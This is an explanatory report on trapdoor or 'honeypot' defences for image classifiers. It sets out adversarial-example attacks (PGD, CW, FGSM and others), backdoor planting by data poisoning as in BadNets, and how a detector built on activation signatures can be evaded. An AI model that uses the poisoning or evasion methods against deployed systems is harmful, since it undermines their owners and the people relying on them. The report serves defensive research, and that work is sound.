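# Honeypot defences against adversarial examples: planted backdoors that attract and expose attacks

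## What are adversarial examples, backdoors and honeypots?

A honeypot defence protects a neural network with a weakness that the network's owner plants in it. Anyone searching for a way to fool the network should find the planted weakness before any natural one. The owner knows what internal activity the planted weakness produces and can therefore recognise the attack. The best-known design is the trapdoor defence, which Shan, Wenger and colleagues presented in *Gotta Catch 'Em All* (2020) after circulating a first version in 2019. It catches attacks called adversarial examples by using a backdoor, a technique borrowed from attackers, as a honeypot, an old trick from network security.

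### Adversarial examples

An image classifier is a function $F$ that takes an image $x$ and returns a probability for each of a fixed set of classes. Its answer is the class with the highest probability. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly to make the model give a wrong output. The change is called the perturbation, and it can be very small. In an extreme case, Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, made Inception v3, a large photo classifier, give wrong answers by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel. The attacker does not always need to feed files directly into the model. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, printed adversarial images on an office printer, photographed the sheets with a phone and ran the cropped photos through Inception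 v3, which still misclassified a large fraction of them.

An attacker finds such an input by a search that resembles training. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss $\ell(F(x), y)$, which measures how far the output is from the correct class $y$. The usual choice, cross-entropy loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to $y$, so a low loss means a confident answer of $y$. The attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the pixels instead. In an untargeted attack, any wrong answer will do, so the attacker raises the loss on the true class. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks one wrong class, $y_t$, and lowers the loss on that class, as the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) explains. Untargeted attacks often cause uninteresting mistakes, such as confusing one breed of sled dog with another. Shan and colleagues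 tested their defence on targeted attacks.

The attacker's changes also need a limit, or the search could replace the picture with a different one. The limit $\varepsilon$ usually caps the largest change to any single pixel, a measure written as $L_\infty$. On the common brightness scale from 0 to 255, $\varepsilon = 10$ lets every pixel change at once, each by up to ten levels in either direction. Kurakin and colleagues kept most of their experiments to $\varepsilon \le 16$ because people see changes of that size as faint noise, if at all.

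The standard search method is projected gradient descent (PGD). One step of its targeted form is

$$x_{n+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\Big\{\, x_n - \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\, \ell(F(x_n), y_t)\big) \Big\}$$

Here $x$ is the original image and $x_n$ the altered image after $n$ steps. The gradient $\nabla_x \ell$ holds one number per pixel, which gives the rate at which the loss on $y_t$ would rise if that pixel became brighter. The sign function keeps only the direction of each number, plus or minus, so that every pixel moves by the same amount $\alpha$, the step size. The minus sign in front of $\alpha$ sends each pixel the way that lowers the loss. Finally, Clip pulls back any pixel that has strayed more than $\varepsilon$ from its original value or has left the range from 0 to 255. Kurakin and colleagues used $\alpha = 1$ and, for $\varepsilon = 16$, twenty steps. They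 started from the original image, while later versions start from a random point close to it. (Shan and colleagues print the formula with a plus sign, which would push the image away from $y_t$; the minus sign is the one that fits a targeted attack.)

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) used the untargeted form of PGD to study where such a search ends. For each of several images of handwritten digits and small objects, they restarted the search from 100,000 random points within the limit. The end points lay far apart, yet the loss at all of them was nearly the same. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would find much better ones. An ordinary network therefore seems to have many end points that are about equally good for an attacker, and a planted weakness has to draw the search away from all of them.

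Five other attacks recur in the tests of trapdoors:

- The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single large step in the direction that PGD follows in many small ones.
- The Carlini-Wagner attack (CW) minimises the size of the perturbation plus $c$ times the loss on $y_t$, and finds a good value for the weight $c$ by binary search.
- Elastic Net, from *EAD* (2017), adds a penalty on the sum of all pixel changes, which favours perturbations that touch few pixels, and includes the $L_2$ (straight-line distance) version of such an attack as a special case.
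- Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) deals with defences that block the gradient: it swaps the blocking layer for a smooth stand-in when it computes the gradient, and then proceeds as another attack would, in these tests PGD.
- Simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA) does without gradients, and instead tries small random changes and watches how the loss responds.

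An adversarial example made on one model often fools another, which is called transfer. An attacker who cannot see inside a model can therefore train a substitute, create adversarial examples on it, and use them against the original. Transfer may also let attackers avoid a planted weakness if they can obtain a similar model without one. Carlini and Wagner argue that any defence must show that it breaks transfer from an unprotected model.

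### Backdoors

Adversarial examples exploit flaws that nobody intended. A backdoor is a learned association that makes a model output a fixed class whenever a particular pattern, the trigger, is present, while the model behaves normally otherwise. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) contrasts the two by describing adversarial inputs as "bugs in non-malicious models". The paper focuses on a customer who pays someone else to train a network. The customer will test the network on held-out images, but none of them contains the trigger, so the test doesn't reveal the backdoor.

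The usual way to install a backdoor is data poisoning, which means tampering with the training set. The attacker copies a random share of the training images, adds the trigger to the copies, labels them with the class that the trigger should produce, and trains the network on the clean and poisoned images together. Maaroof (2025), in the textbook *Winning the Battle for Secure ML*, gives the example of adding a small patch to some pictures of cats and labelling them "dog", so that the trained model calls any animal with the patch a dog. Training lowers the loss on all the images, whether or not their labels are correct, and the easiest way to do so is to learn both the real task and a shortcut from the patch to the label. A backdoor works if the model stays highly accurate on clean inputs and nearly always gives the chosen class on triggered ones.

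Networks easily learn such shortcuts. Gu and colleagues first used handwritten digits, with one bright pixel in the bottom right corner as the trigger. They tried all 90 pairings of a true digit with a false one. The error rate on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and at most 0.09% of the triggered images did not get the false label. They then used American traffic signs, with a trigger the size of a Post-it note. The backdoored network classified between 90% and 94% of triggered stop signs as speed limits, depending on the picture on the note. They also stuck a yellow note to a real stop sign near their office, and the network classified a photograph of it as a speed limit with 95% confidence.

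A backdoor can also make a network less accurate on clean images. In the sign experiments, average accuracy on clean images stayed within three percentage points of the original network's 90.0%, but accuracy on genuine speed-limit signs, the class the trigger led to, fell from 88.3% to between 76.3% and 84.7%. A defender who plants backdoors therefore has to check accuracy on each class as well as the average.

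The most useful finding for the later defence was that a backdoor shows up in a network's internal activations, which this report writes as $g(x)$ for an input $x$, as well as in its final answer. Gu and colleagues averaged the activity of the neurons in the last convolutional layer of a traffic-sign network, once over clean images and once over triggered ones. Three groups of neurons became active only when the trigger was present, and the trigger did not affect the other neurons. A defender who has planted the backdoor can record these activations in advance.

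Attackers have since made triggers much harder to see. *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (2025) treats BadNets as the first attack of this kind and describes later versions with triggers too faint for people to notice, and one in which a second model generates the trigger. Trapdoors use the older, simpler method.

### Triggers that nobody planted

Ordinary networks already have something close to a backdoor, because a single perturbation can cause errors on most inputs. This is called a universal adversarial perturbation, whereas the attacks described so far compute a new perturbation for every image. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) built one by going through a set of images one at a time. Whenever the current perturbation failed to fool an image, they computed the smallest extra change that would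 move that image into another class, added it to the perturbation, and shrank the sum back within the size limit.

"Universal adversarial perturbations" reports tests on six image classifiers. For each one, the researchers used 10,000 training images to find a single pattern that could be added to any image, changing each pixel by at most ten brightness levels. On 50,000 images not used in the search, these patterns changed 78% to 94% of the answers, depending on the classifier. The pattern computed on the classifier VGG-19 also changed more than half of the answers of each of the other five.

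Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues mapped the errors that a fixed adversarial pattern caused in GoogLeNet. The network misclassified images from most classes as one of a few "dominant labels", which the method had not targeted. The researchers suspected that these labels take up large regions of the space of possible images. Because the pattern sends almost any picture to one of a few classes, it works much like a backdoor trigger, except that the attacker has to find it and, with this method, cannot choose the class.

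Natural shortcuts of this kind are hard to train away. The researchers trained one network further on images, about half of which carried such perturbations, and a newly computed perturbation still fooled it on 76% of images, down from 94%. An attacker's search could plausibly end at a planted backdoor, since a backdoor is a stronger version of the shortcuts that such searches already find. But the search could also end at a natural shortcut, because those remain in the model after the backdoor is planted.

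### From decoy servers to decoy weaknesses

In network security, a honeypot is a decoy server, account or file that looks worth attacking but has no real use. Legitimate users have no reason to touch it, so almost any contact with it is probably from an intruder, whose methods the administrators can then study.

By 2019, researchers had proposed many defences against adversarial examples, but adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence, had broken or badly weakened one after another. Defensive distillation, which trains a network on the probabilities that a first network outputs, cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner then built new attacks that succeeded every time.

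Shan and colleagues concluded that it might be impossible in practice to stop attackers from finding adversarial examples, and proposed to influence which ones they find. The model's owner trains a backdoor, called a trapdoor and written $\Delta$, into the model for each class that needs protection. An attack aimed at a protected class should then find an input that produces internal activations like those the trapdoor produces. This is the backdoor technique of Gu and colleagues, except that the defender plants the trigger and wants attackers to find something like it, whereas an attacker who planted it would keep it secret and use it.

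Honest users never visit a decoy server, but they send their pictures through the same classifier that attackers probe. Using the classifier is therefore not evidence of an attack, so the defender has to score every input by how closely it resembles the trapdoor and flag those above a cut-off. This test can wrongly flag honest inputs or miss attacks.

### Measuring a detector

A detector of this sort gives each input a score and flags it if the score exceeds a threshold $\tau$. The detection rate is the share of adversarial inputs that it flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless inputs that it flags. Lowering $\tau$ raises both, so a detection rate is hard to interpret without its FPR. Shan and colleagues mostly report detection at an FPR of 5%, and sometimes at 2%.

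An FPR of 5% may be higher than it sounds. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 images sent to a classifier are adversarial and the detector catches nine of them. It would also raise about 500 false alarms. Whether the classifier's owner can accept that many depends on how each alarm is handled. Having a person check the image takes much more effort than asking the user to take the photo again.

To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers vary $\tau$ across all its values and plot the detection rate against the FPR. The area under this curve, the AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial input scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, counting ties as half. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is equivalent to random guessing. Because the AUC includes false positive rates too high to accept in practice, a detector can have a high AUC and still perform poorly at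 the low rates that matter.

All these numbers depend on what the attacker knows. Shan and colleagues assume throughout that attackers have the trapdoored model itself, weights included, and can therefore compute gradients on it. Their basic assumptions deny attackers the training data and the detector, which the owner is supposed to keep secure and to replace, together with the trapdoor, if it ever leaks. Within that setting they distinguish three levels of knowledge:

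- A static attacker is unaware of the defence and treats the model as an ordinary one.
- A skilled attacker knows that the model contains trapdoors and that the detector examines internal activations, but does not know what the trapdoors look like.
- An oracle attacker knows the trapdoor exactly, including its shape, position and intensity.

An oracle attacker, who knows the trapdoor and the model, can also compute the trapdoor's signature $S$, the model's average internal activation on inputs that contain the trapdoor. In the basic design, the threshold $\tau$ is then almost the only part of the detector still hidden. Shan and colleagues therefore treat the detection rate against oracle attackers as the lower bound on their defence's performance.

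## How is a trapdoor built into a classifier, and how does it expose an attack?

The simplest trapdoor defence protects a single class. Shan and colleagues give the example of a traffic-sign classifier whose owner wants to catch anyone trying to pass off another sign as a 20 km/h speed limit, the protected label $y_t$. The owner blends a faint pattern into copies of some training images and trains the network to output $y_t$ whenever the pattern is present. The owner also records the internal activations that the pattern causes and compares the activations of every later input with that record. To protect every class, the owner repeats these steps with a different pattern for each.

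### Blending the pattern into an image

A trapdoor $\Delta$ has three parts: a noise pattern $\delta$ with the same dimensions as the image, a mask $M$ that marks where the pattern goes, and a mask ratio $\kappa$ that sets its strength. Shan and colleagues compute each value of the new image $x'$ as

$$x' = (1 - m)\,x + m\,\delta$$

The formula applies separately to each colour channel (red, green or blue) of each pixel, and $m$ is the mask's value there. A mask value of 0 leaves the pixel unchanged, and a value of 1 replaces it with the pattern. Shan and colleagues use 0 outside the trapdoor and $\kappa = 0.1$ inside it, so each affected pixel keeps 90% of its original value and takes 10% from the pattern. They abbreviate the result as $x + \Delta$, but the operation is a weighted average, so the change to a pixel depends on its original value.

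The trapdoor used to protect a single class was a 6×6-pixel square in the bottom right corner of the image, with pixel intensities drawn from a normal distribution. In the 32×32-pixel traffic-sign images, the square covered 3.5% of the image.

A pixel inside the square with a value of 200, at a point where the pattern is black ($\delta = 0$), changes to $0.9 \times 200 + 0.1 \times 0 = 180$, which is 20 levels darker. In general the change is $\kappa(\delta - x)$. The largest change is $0.1 \times 255 = 25.5$ levels, when a white pattern falls on a black pixel or a black pattern on a white one. This is faint enough that Shan and colleagues raised $\kappa$ to 1 in their sample pictures to make the trapdoor stand out.

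### Why an attacker usually cannot copy the pattern

A change of 25.5 levels looks small but is large for an adversarial example. Attacks on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, are commonly limited to changing each pixel by $\varepsilon = 8$ levels, and Shan and colleagues set the same limit for four of their six attacks. Under that limit, the attacker can reproduce the trapdoor exactly only where the image and the pattern differ by 80 levels or less, since $0.1 \times 80 = 8$. The pixel in the example would have to go from 200 to 180, but the attacker can lower it only to 192. Most images will have at least a few pixels in the corner square that the attacker cannot change enough.

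In total, the attacker can change the image about nine times as much as the trapdoor does, but only by spreading small changes over the whole image. A 32×32 colour image holds 3,072 values, and changing each by 8 levels adds up to 24,576 levels. The trapdoor alters 108 values by at most 2,754 levels altogether. An attack can therefore push the network's activations towards those that the trapdoor causes without reproducing the trapdoor's pattern.

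The experiments fit this arithmetic. In the 2019 version of their paper, Shan and colleagues report that most attacks did not reproduce even highly obvious trapdoor patterns. The exceptions were CW and Elastic Net, which weigh the size of the perturbation against the loss instead of setting a fixed limit per pixel. Searching incoming images for the square would therefore miss most attacks, so a defender has to look inside the network.

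Attackers look for small perturbations, so they should be more likely to find a small trapdoor, but a network has trouble learning a pattern that is too small. The 2019 tests on a traffic-sign network suggest that a wide range of sizes and positions works. Shan and colleagues varied the square from 1.5% to 87.9% of the image (roughly from 4×4 to 30×30 pixels) and, in a separate test, moved it to 50 random positions. Detection stayed above 80% throughout, at a false positive rate of 5%. It also stayed above 83% for mask ratios below 0.3. The attackers in these tests knew nothing of the defence. Tuning the pattern is still worthwhile, because 80% is well below the rates that the paper reports for its standard settings.

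### Training the network

The owner labels the trapdoored copies $y_t$ and adds them to the original training set, just as an attacker does when planting a backdoor. Shan and colleagues then look for network weights $\theta$ that minimise a loss with two parts:

$$\min_\theta \;\; \ell(F_\theta(x), y) \;+\; \lambda \cdot \ell(F_\theta(x + \Delta), y_t) \qquad \text{for all } x \text{ with } y \neq y_t$$

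The first part is the ordinary loss on the clean image and its correct class $y$. The second part is the loss on the same image with the trapdoor added and the protected label $y_t$ as the target. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the second part counts. The condition $y \neq y_t$ applies only to the second part. A picture of a 20 km/h sign already has the label $y_t$, so the network would learn nothing about the trapdoor from it, but the network still needs clean pictures of such signs to learn the class.

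Suppose a network without a trapdoor gives "stop" a probability of 0.9 when shown a stop sign. With cross-entropy as the loss, the first part is $-\ln 0.9 \approx 0.11$. Adding the square to the sign hardly changes the network's output, so the speed limit gets a probability of perhaps 0.01 and the second part is $-\ln 0.01 \approx 4.6$. With $\lambda = 1$, the second part makes up nearly all of the loss, so training first teaches the network to link the square to the speed limit. Once the stop sign with the square gets a probability of 0.98 for the speed limit, the second part falls to 0.02. The two pictures differ only in the square, so the network can make both parts small only by responding to it.

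Two measurements show whether the training worked. Normal classification accuracy is the share of clean test images that the network classifies correctly, and it should match that of a network without a trapdoor. The trapdoor success rate is the share of trapdoored test images that the network assigns to $y_t$. Shan and colleagues chose settings that gave a success rate above 97% on every dataset, and found that a single trapdoor had a negligible effect on normal accuracy.

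The number of trapdoored images matters more than the look of the trapdoor. Shan and colleagues define the injection ratio as the number of trapdoored images divided by the number of clean ones. On traffic signs, the network could not learn the trapdoor at ratios below 0.03, so detection failed. In their 2019 tests, raising the ratio lowered normal accuracy by 2.75% in total. The final paper is inconsistent about the ratio it used. Its table of settings lists 0.5 for all datasets, but the text gives 0.1 for three of them and 0.01 for face recognition. With some 35,000 clean traffic signs, a ratio of 0.5 means about 17,600 trapdoored images and a ratio of 0.1 means about 3,500, so anyone repeating the experiments would have to try both.

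Shan and colleagues also never state whether they trained their networks from scratch or fine-tuned existing ones by training them further on the new images. Most of the evidence suggests training from scratch. They add the trapdoored images to the full training set, and they compare the number of passes through the data with the number the original network needed, which makes most sense if both networks started from scratch. But their description starts from "an original model", and in 2019 they advised replacing a trapdoor by embedding a new one in the original clean network, which sounds more like fine-tuning. The difference mainly affects the amount of computation, since fine-tuning usually takes a fraction of a full training run.

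### Recording the signature and setting the threshold

After training, the owner measures what the trapdoor does inside the network. The activations $g(x)$ come from the layer just before the softmax layer, which is the final layer and turns the network's scores into probabilities. In the traffic-sign network this layer has 512 neurons, so $g(x)$ is a list of 512 numbers. The signature is their average over trapdoored images:

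$$S = \mathbb{E}_{x:\,F_\theta(x) \neq y_t}\; g(x + \Delta)$$

$\mathbb{E}$ is the average over images that the network would not assign to $y_t$ without the trapdoor. In practice the owner runs a sample of images through the network; Shan and colleagues mention hundreds of test images in the 2019 version. Averaging over many different signs should reduce the effect of features specific to any one sign and leave what the trapdoor adds to all of them.

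The signature comes from the last layer before softmax by default, but other layers can also work. On traffic signs, Shan and colleagues found a usable signature in every layer after the first two convolutional ones, and in a random selection of around 900 neurons from those later layers. They suggest that the early layers respond mostly to raw pixels and so carry less information about a trapdoor that has the same effect on every picture.

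To compare a new input with the signature, the detector computes the cosine similarity of the two lists of numbers:

$$\cos(g(x), S) = \frac{g(x) \cdot S}{\lVert g(x) \rVert \, \lVert S \rVert}$$

The numerator multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. The denominator divides by the lengths of both lists, so the result depends on the relative activity of the neurons and not on its overall strength. A value of 1 means the proportions are identical. In the 2019 version, Shan and colleagues write that they tried other measures and found this one the most accurate. In the final paper, they leave the search for the best measure to future work.

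The detector flags an input if its similarity to the signature exceeds the threshold $\tau$. The owner sets $\tau$ using images known to be harmless. For a false positive rate of 5%, the owner computes each image's similarity to the signature and sets $\tau$ at the 95th percentile. With 1,000 images, $\tau$ is the 950th similarity from lowest to highest, which leaves 50 images above it. This step needs no adversarial examples, so the owner does not have to guess which attack will come. The false positive rate will stay at 5% only if the images that users send resemble the ones used to set $\tau$.

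### A worked example

Suppose a network has two classes, stop signs and the protected speed limit, and only three neurons in the layer before softmax. Its last layer uses the first neuron's activation as the score for "stop" and the sum of the other two activations as the score for the speed limit. The network predicts the class with the higher score.

The owner runs three trapdoored stop signs through the network and gets the activations (4, 3, 6), (1, 2, 7) and (1, 4, 5). The network scores all three higher for the speed limit, as it should. Their average is the signature, $S = (2, 3, 6)$, whose length is $\sqrt{4 + 9 + 36} = 7$. Harmless images give a 95th percentile of, say, 0.80, which becomes $\tau$. Three new inputs then arrive:

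| Input | $g(x)$ | Score for "stop" | Score for speed limit | Network's answer | Similarity to $S$ | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean stop sign | (4, 3, 0) | 4 | 3 | Stop | 17/35 ≈ 0.49 | No |
| Clean speed-limit sign | (0, 5, 1) | 0 | 6 | Speed limit | 21/35.7 ≈ 0.59 | No |
| Stop sign altered by an attacker | (2, 1, 2) | 2 | 3 | Speed limit | 19/21 ≈ 0.90 | Yes |

The attacker's picture contains no trapdoor, and its activations are less than half as strong as the signature (a length of 3 against 7). The similarity is still high, mainly because the third neuron is active in both. This neuron reacts to the trapdoor and hardly at all to real signs, and it contributes 12 of the 19 in the numerator.

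Real similarities can be much lower than those in the table. In 2019, Shan and colleagues reported average similarities of 0.06 for harmless images and 0.44 for adversarial ones, for a single protected class in their face-recognition network. Adversarial images can be detected without closely matching the trapdoor's activations because harmless images score much lower.

The second row of the table suggests that real members of the protected class may be more likely than other images to set off false alarms. Real speed-limit signs and trapdoored images both have to produce a high score for the speed limit, so their activations must have something in common. An overall false positive rate of 5% could hide this problem. If all 43 classes of traffic sign were equally common, 20 km/h signs would make up about 2.3% of the inputs, and a detector could flag every one of them and still stay within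 5%. Shan and colleagues do not break down their false positive rates by class, so it is unclear how often real members of the protected class are flagged.

### What happens to an attacked input

The network still gives the wrong answer. In the third row it classifies the altered stop sign as a speed limit, which is what the attacker wanted, and a trapdoor does nothing to prevent that. With the detector switched off, nearly all of the attacks that Shan and colleagues ran on trapdoored networks succeeded more than 90% of the time, roughly as often as on networks without trapdoors. All of the protection comes from the separate signature check, which rejects the input and raises an alarm before anyone acts on the answer. (Some later designs change the output instead.)

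The check also does not recover what the picture originally showed. It only indicates that someone has probably tampered with it. That may be enough for a face-recognition gate, which can keep the door shut and call a guard. A moving car needs more, because it still has to choose a speed after rejecting a road sign.

Planting a trapdoor also adds a weakness to the network. Anyone who learned $\Delta$ could blend the square into almost any picture and make the network classify it as $y_t$. But the detector works best on these pictures, because the owner computed the signature from ones just like them.

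### What has to stay secret

*Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning*, a 2020 review of backdoor research, describes the trapdoor defence as easy to implement because the owner only has to implant a backdoor before deployment. That is a fair description of the training, but running the defence also requires a filter that reads the network's activations on every input, and the owner has to prevent attackers from obtaining that filter.

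Shan and colleagues assume the attacker has the network's weights but not the detector or the training data, whose trapdoored images would reveal the pattern. The attacker therefore first computes an adversarial example on a private copy of the network, without the detector, and then submits it to the owner's system, where the detector checks it. An attacker who also had the detector could test each example in private and submit only one that passes.

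This division is plausible for an online service whose network has leaked but whose filter runs on the company's own servers. It is harder to maintain in a device that customers own, such as a camera or a car, because the device contains both the network and the filter, and an attacker who can extract one can probably extract the other. In the 2019 version, Shan and colleagues therefore advise owners to store the signatures separately from the network.

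The 2019 version describes two ways to replace the trapdoor if the secret leaks. If the owner has kept the original clean network, they can embed a new trapdoor in it. Otherwise, they must first make the network unlearn the old trapdoor, for instance by training it on trapdoored images with their correct labels, and then embed a new one. Both methods require the owner to discover the leak, do more training, record a new signature and set a new threshold.

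## How can every class be protected at once?

A single trapdoor exposes only attacks aimed at its own class. The traffic-sign network has 43 classes, and an attacker who wants a stop sign read as "priority road" has no reason to go near a trapdoor for the 20 km/h limit. The detector also has no "priority road" signature to compare the altered picture with.

A few trapdoors may be enough if only a few wrong answers matter. If a face-recognition gate recognises 1,283 people but opens for only 20 of them, 20 trapdoors cover every attack meant to open it. A car that reads road signs would need more, because many different misreadings could cause an accident. Shan and colleagues therefore also train networks with a separate trapdoor for every class.

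### Training with one trapdoor per class

Write $\Delta_t$ for the trapdoor that leads to class $y_t$. The loss for a single trapdoor had one term for the clean image and one for the trapdoored copy. The all-label loss has a trapdoor term for every class except the image's own:

$$\min_\theta \;\; \ell(F_\theta(x), y) \;+\; \lambda \sum_{y_t \neq y} \ell(F_\theta(x + \Delta_t), y_t)$$

For a stop sign, the sum has 42 terms. The network has to classify the clean picture as "stop", the picture with the first trapdoor as "20 km/h", the picture with another trapdoor as "priority road", and so on. The sum leaves out the image's own class for the same reason the single-trapdoor loss does.

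Computing the whole sum would take a great deal of computation with many classes. The face-recognition dataset has 375,645 training images and 1,283 people, so pairing each image with each of the other 1,282 trapdoors would produce about 480 million pictures. The owner instead trains on a sample of these pairs, whose size depends on which of the paper's two injection ratios, 0.5 or 0.01, is right. If the ratio counts all trapdoors together, 0.5 means about 188,000 trapdoored images for the face network, or roughly 146 per trapdoor. A ratio of 0.01 means about three per trapdoor, which seems too few for a network to learn anything reliable.

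### Keeping the trapdoors distinct

Each trapdoor needs its own signature, so the trapdoors must cause different activations inside the network. The small square in the bottom right corner cannot protect 43 classes at once. Shan and colleagues instead build each trapdoor from five squares of 3×3 pixels at random positions. They draw the pixel intensities from a normal distribution, choosing its mean and spread separately for each trapdoor. One trapdoor may therefore consist of dark, nearly uniform squares, and another of bright, speckled ones.

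The five squares cover 45 pixels if none overlap, or 4.4% of a 32×32 image, slightly more than the single 6×6 square did. On the 224×224 face images, the squares are 21 pixels wide, which keeps the proportion the same.

A 3×3 square fits into a 32×32 image in 900 positions, so there are nearly five trillion sets of five positions to choose from. If the positions are chosen at random, with all equally likely, about half of all pairs of trapdoors will overlap somewhere. The overlap is usually small, and the noise differs as well, so the network can still tell the two trapdoors apart. Shan and colleagues choose patterns that look different, and hope that they will also produce different activations.

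### Checking an input

After training, the owner records a signature $S_t$ and sets a threshold $\tau_t$ for each class. The detector then handles a new input $x$ in three steps:

1. It reads the class $y_t$ that the network has assigned to $x$.
2. It computes the cosine similarity between $g(x)$ and $S_t$, the signature for that class only.
3. It flags the input if the similarity exceeds $\tau_t$.

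If an attacker has altered a stop sign so that the network classifies it as "priority road", the detector uses only the signature for "priority road" and skips the other 42. This is safe because a targeted attack succeeds only if the network outputs the attacker's chosen class, so the detector can use that output to select which trapdoor to check.

Checking only one signature also reduces false alarms. Suppose the detector compared every picture with all 43 signatures, each with a 5% false positive rate. If the false alarms were independent, $1 - 0.95^{43}$, or about 89%, of harmless pictures would exceed at least one threshold.

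The procedure makes the thresholds harder to set. With a single trapdoor, any extra risk of false alarms falls on genuine members of the protected class, but in the all-label version it falls on every correctly classified picture, because the detector compares each one with the signature of its own class. The owner should therefore set $\tau_t$ using harmless pictures that the network assigns to $y_t$, since the detector compares no others with $S_t$. Shan and colleagues say only that they compute each threshold as in the single-label case.

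With many classes there may be few such pictures. The face dataset has 64,150 test images, or 50 per person on average. The threshold for a 5% false positive rate would depend on the two or three highest similarities among those 50, and the threshold for a 2% rate on the single highest. These thresholds would be quite imprecise for individual people, even if the average false positive rate over all 1,283 were correct.

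### Attacks that aim at no particular class

An untargeted attack can end in any wrong class. An all-label model has a trapdoor for every class, so the detector always has a signature to check for the class the attack reaches. With a single trapdoor, most untargeted attacks would end in an unprotected class.

It is less certain that the check would catch untargeted attacks. A targeted search lowers the loss on $y_t$, which is also what the trapdoor for $y_t$ does. An untargeted search only has to leave the true class, so it may stop just across the nearest class boundary without coming near the new class's trapdoor. The detection rates for trapdoors all come from targeted attacks, so they don't measure how often the check catches untargeted ones.

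*Confusing and Detecting ML Adversarial Attacks with Injected Attractors* (Zhang, Chang and Lee, 2020) describes a related design that assigns each class a digital watermark, a faint pattern that a decoder can measure in an image. The design adds the decoder's reading for each watermark to the classifier's score for the matching class. An attacker who raises the score of a chosen class therefore tends to strengthen its watermark, and one who lowers the score of the true class tends to weaken that class's watermark. The trapdoor detector has no equivalent of the weakened watermark, because it checks only the class where the attack ends.

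Zhang and colleagues tested untargeted attacks on CIFAR-10, including DeepFool, which searches for the smallest change that produces a wrong answer. Their defence cut DeepFool's success rate to 1.9%, compared with 78.5% or more under three earlier detection methods. The rate was 3.3% when the attack also used the detector's results. Planted patterns can therefore catch untargeted attacks, but this defence uses a different mechanism from trapdoors, so the results are only weak evidence of how well trapdoors would do.

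### Results on four datasets

Shan and colleagues trained all-label networks on four datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), GTSRB (German traffic signs), CIFAR-10 and YouTube Face (faces from videos). They ran six attacks against each class in turn. The attackers did not know about the defence. The table gives accuracy on clean images before and after the trapdoors were added, and the share of adversarial examples detected at a false positive rate of 5%.

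| Dataset | Classes | Clean accuracy | CW | Elastic Net | PGD | BPDA | SPSA | FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 99.2% → 98.6% | 96.8% | 98.6% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 94.1% |
| GTSRB | 43 | 97.3% → 96.3% | 95.6% | 96.5% | 98.1% | 97.6% | 97.2% | 98.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 87.3% → 86.9% | 94.0% | 94.0% | 100% | 99.4% | 100% | 97.3% |
| YouTube Face | 1,283 | 99.4% → 98.8% | 98.7% | 98.2% | 100% | 97.5% | 96.3% | 94.8% |

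The networks learned the trapdoors well. Even in the face network, each of the 1,283 trapdoors led to its intended class at least 97% of the time. The detection rate was at least 94.0% for every combination of dataset and attack. At a false positive rate of 2%, the lowest detection rate was 88.3%, so an owner who wants fewer false alarms could miss nearly 12% of attacks in the worst case, up from 6%.

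The networks lost at most 1.04 percentage points of accuracy, which Shan and colleagues consider slight. The loss looks larger compared with their original error rates. The face network's error rate doubled from 0.6% to 1.2%, and the traffic-sign network's rose from 2.7% to 3.7%, about 130 extra mistakes on the 12,630 test images. The paper reports only averages, so a few classes may have lost more accuracy than the rest, as speed-limit signs did in the backdoored networks of Gu and colleagues.

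Protecting every label increased the number of passes through the training data from 20 to 30 for the traffic-sign and face networks, and did not change it for the other two. From this, Shan and colleagues estimated the extra training at no more than 50%. But their estimate does not account for the number of images in each pass. If the trapdoored copies are added to the clean images at an injection ratio of 0.5, each pass also includes 50% more images. The traffic-sign and face networks would then need about 2.25 times the original computation, and the other two about 1.5 times.

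### How many trapdoors fit into one network?

Each trapdoor requires the network to learn one more pattern for an existing class. Shan and colleagues expect networks to have the capacity for many trapdoors, because earlier work had trained networks to distinguish thousands of classes, and because many networks in use have a large share of neurons that their normal task doesn't use. The face network's 1,283 working trapdoors are more direct evidence of this capacity.

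Detection also requires the activations that a trapdoor causes to differ from those of clean pictures in the same class, and the training loss does nothing to ensure this. The loss does separate trapdoors from each other, since they lead to different classes. But a clean priority-road sign and a stop sign with the priority-road trapdoor should both get the answer "priority road", and the loss is just as low if the network gives them identical activations. The trapdoor would then still work, but the detector couldn't tell the two pictures apart.

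In the 2019 version, adding trapdoors to the face network made clean and adversarial images harder to tell apart. With a single trapdoor, Shan and colleagues measured average similarities of 0.06 for clean images and 0.44 for adversarial ones. With 1,283 trapdoors, the averages rose to 0.76 and 0.90. The gap shrank from 0.38 to 0.14, so the threshold had to go up, and more attacks fell below it. Detection fell as low as 87.04% for SPSA and 88.69% for CW.

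They explained at the time that so many trapdoors are hard to keep distinct from each other and from clean images. In the final paper, they suspect that trapdoors interfere with each other and weaken the shortcuts meant to attract attacks. The switch to comparing each clean image with its own class's signature might also explain part of the rise from 0.06 to 0.76. They don't say which clean images they averaged over, so the causes are hard to separate.

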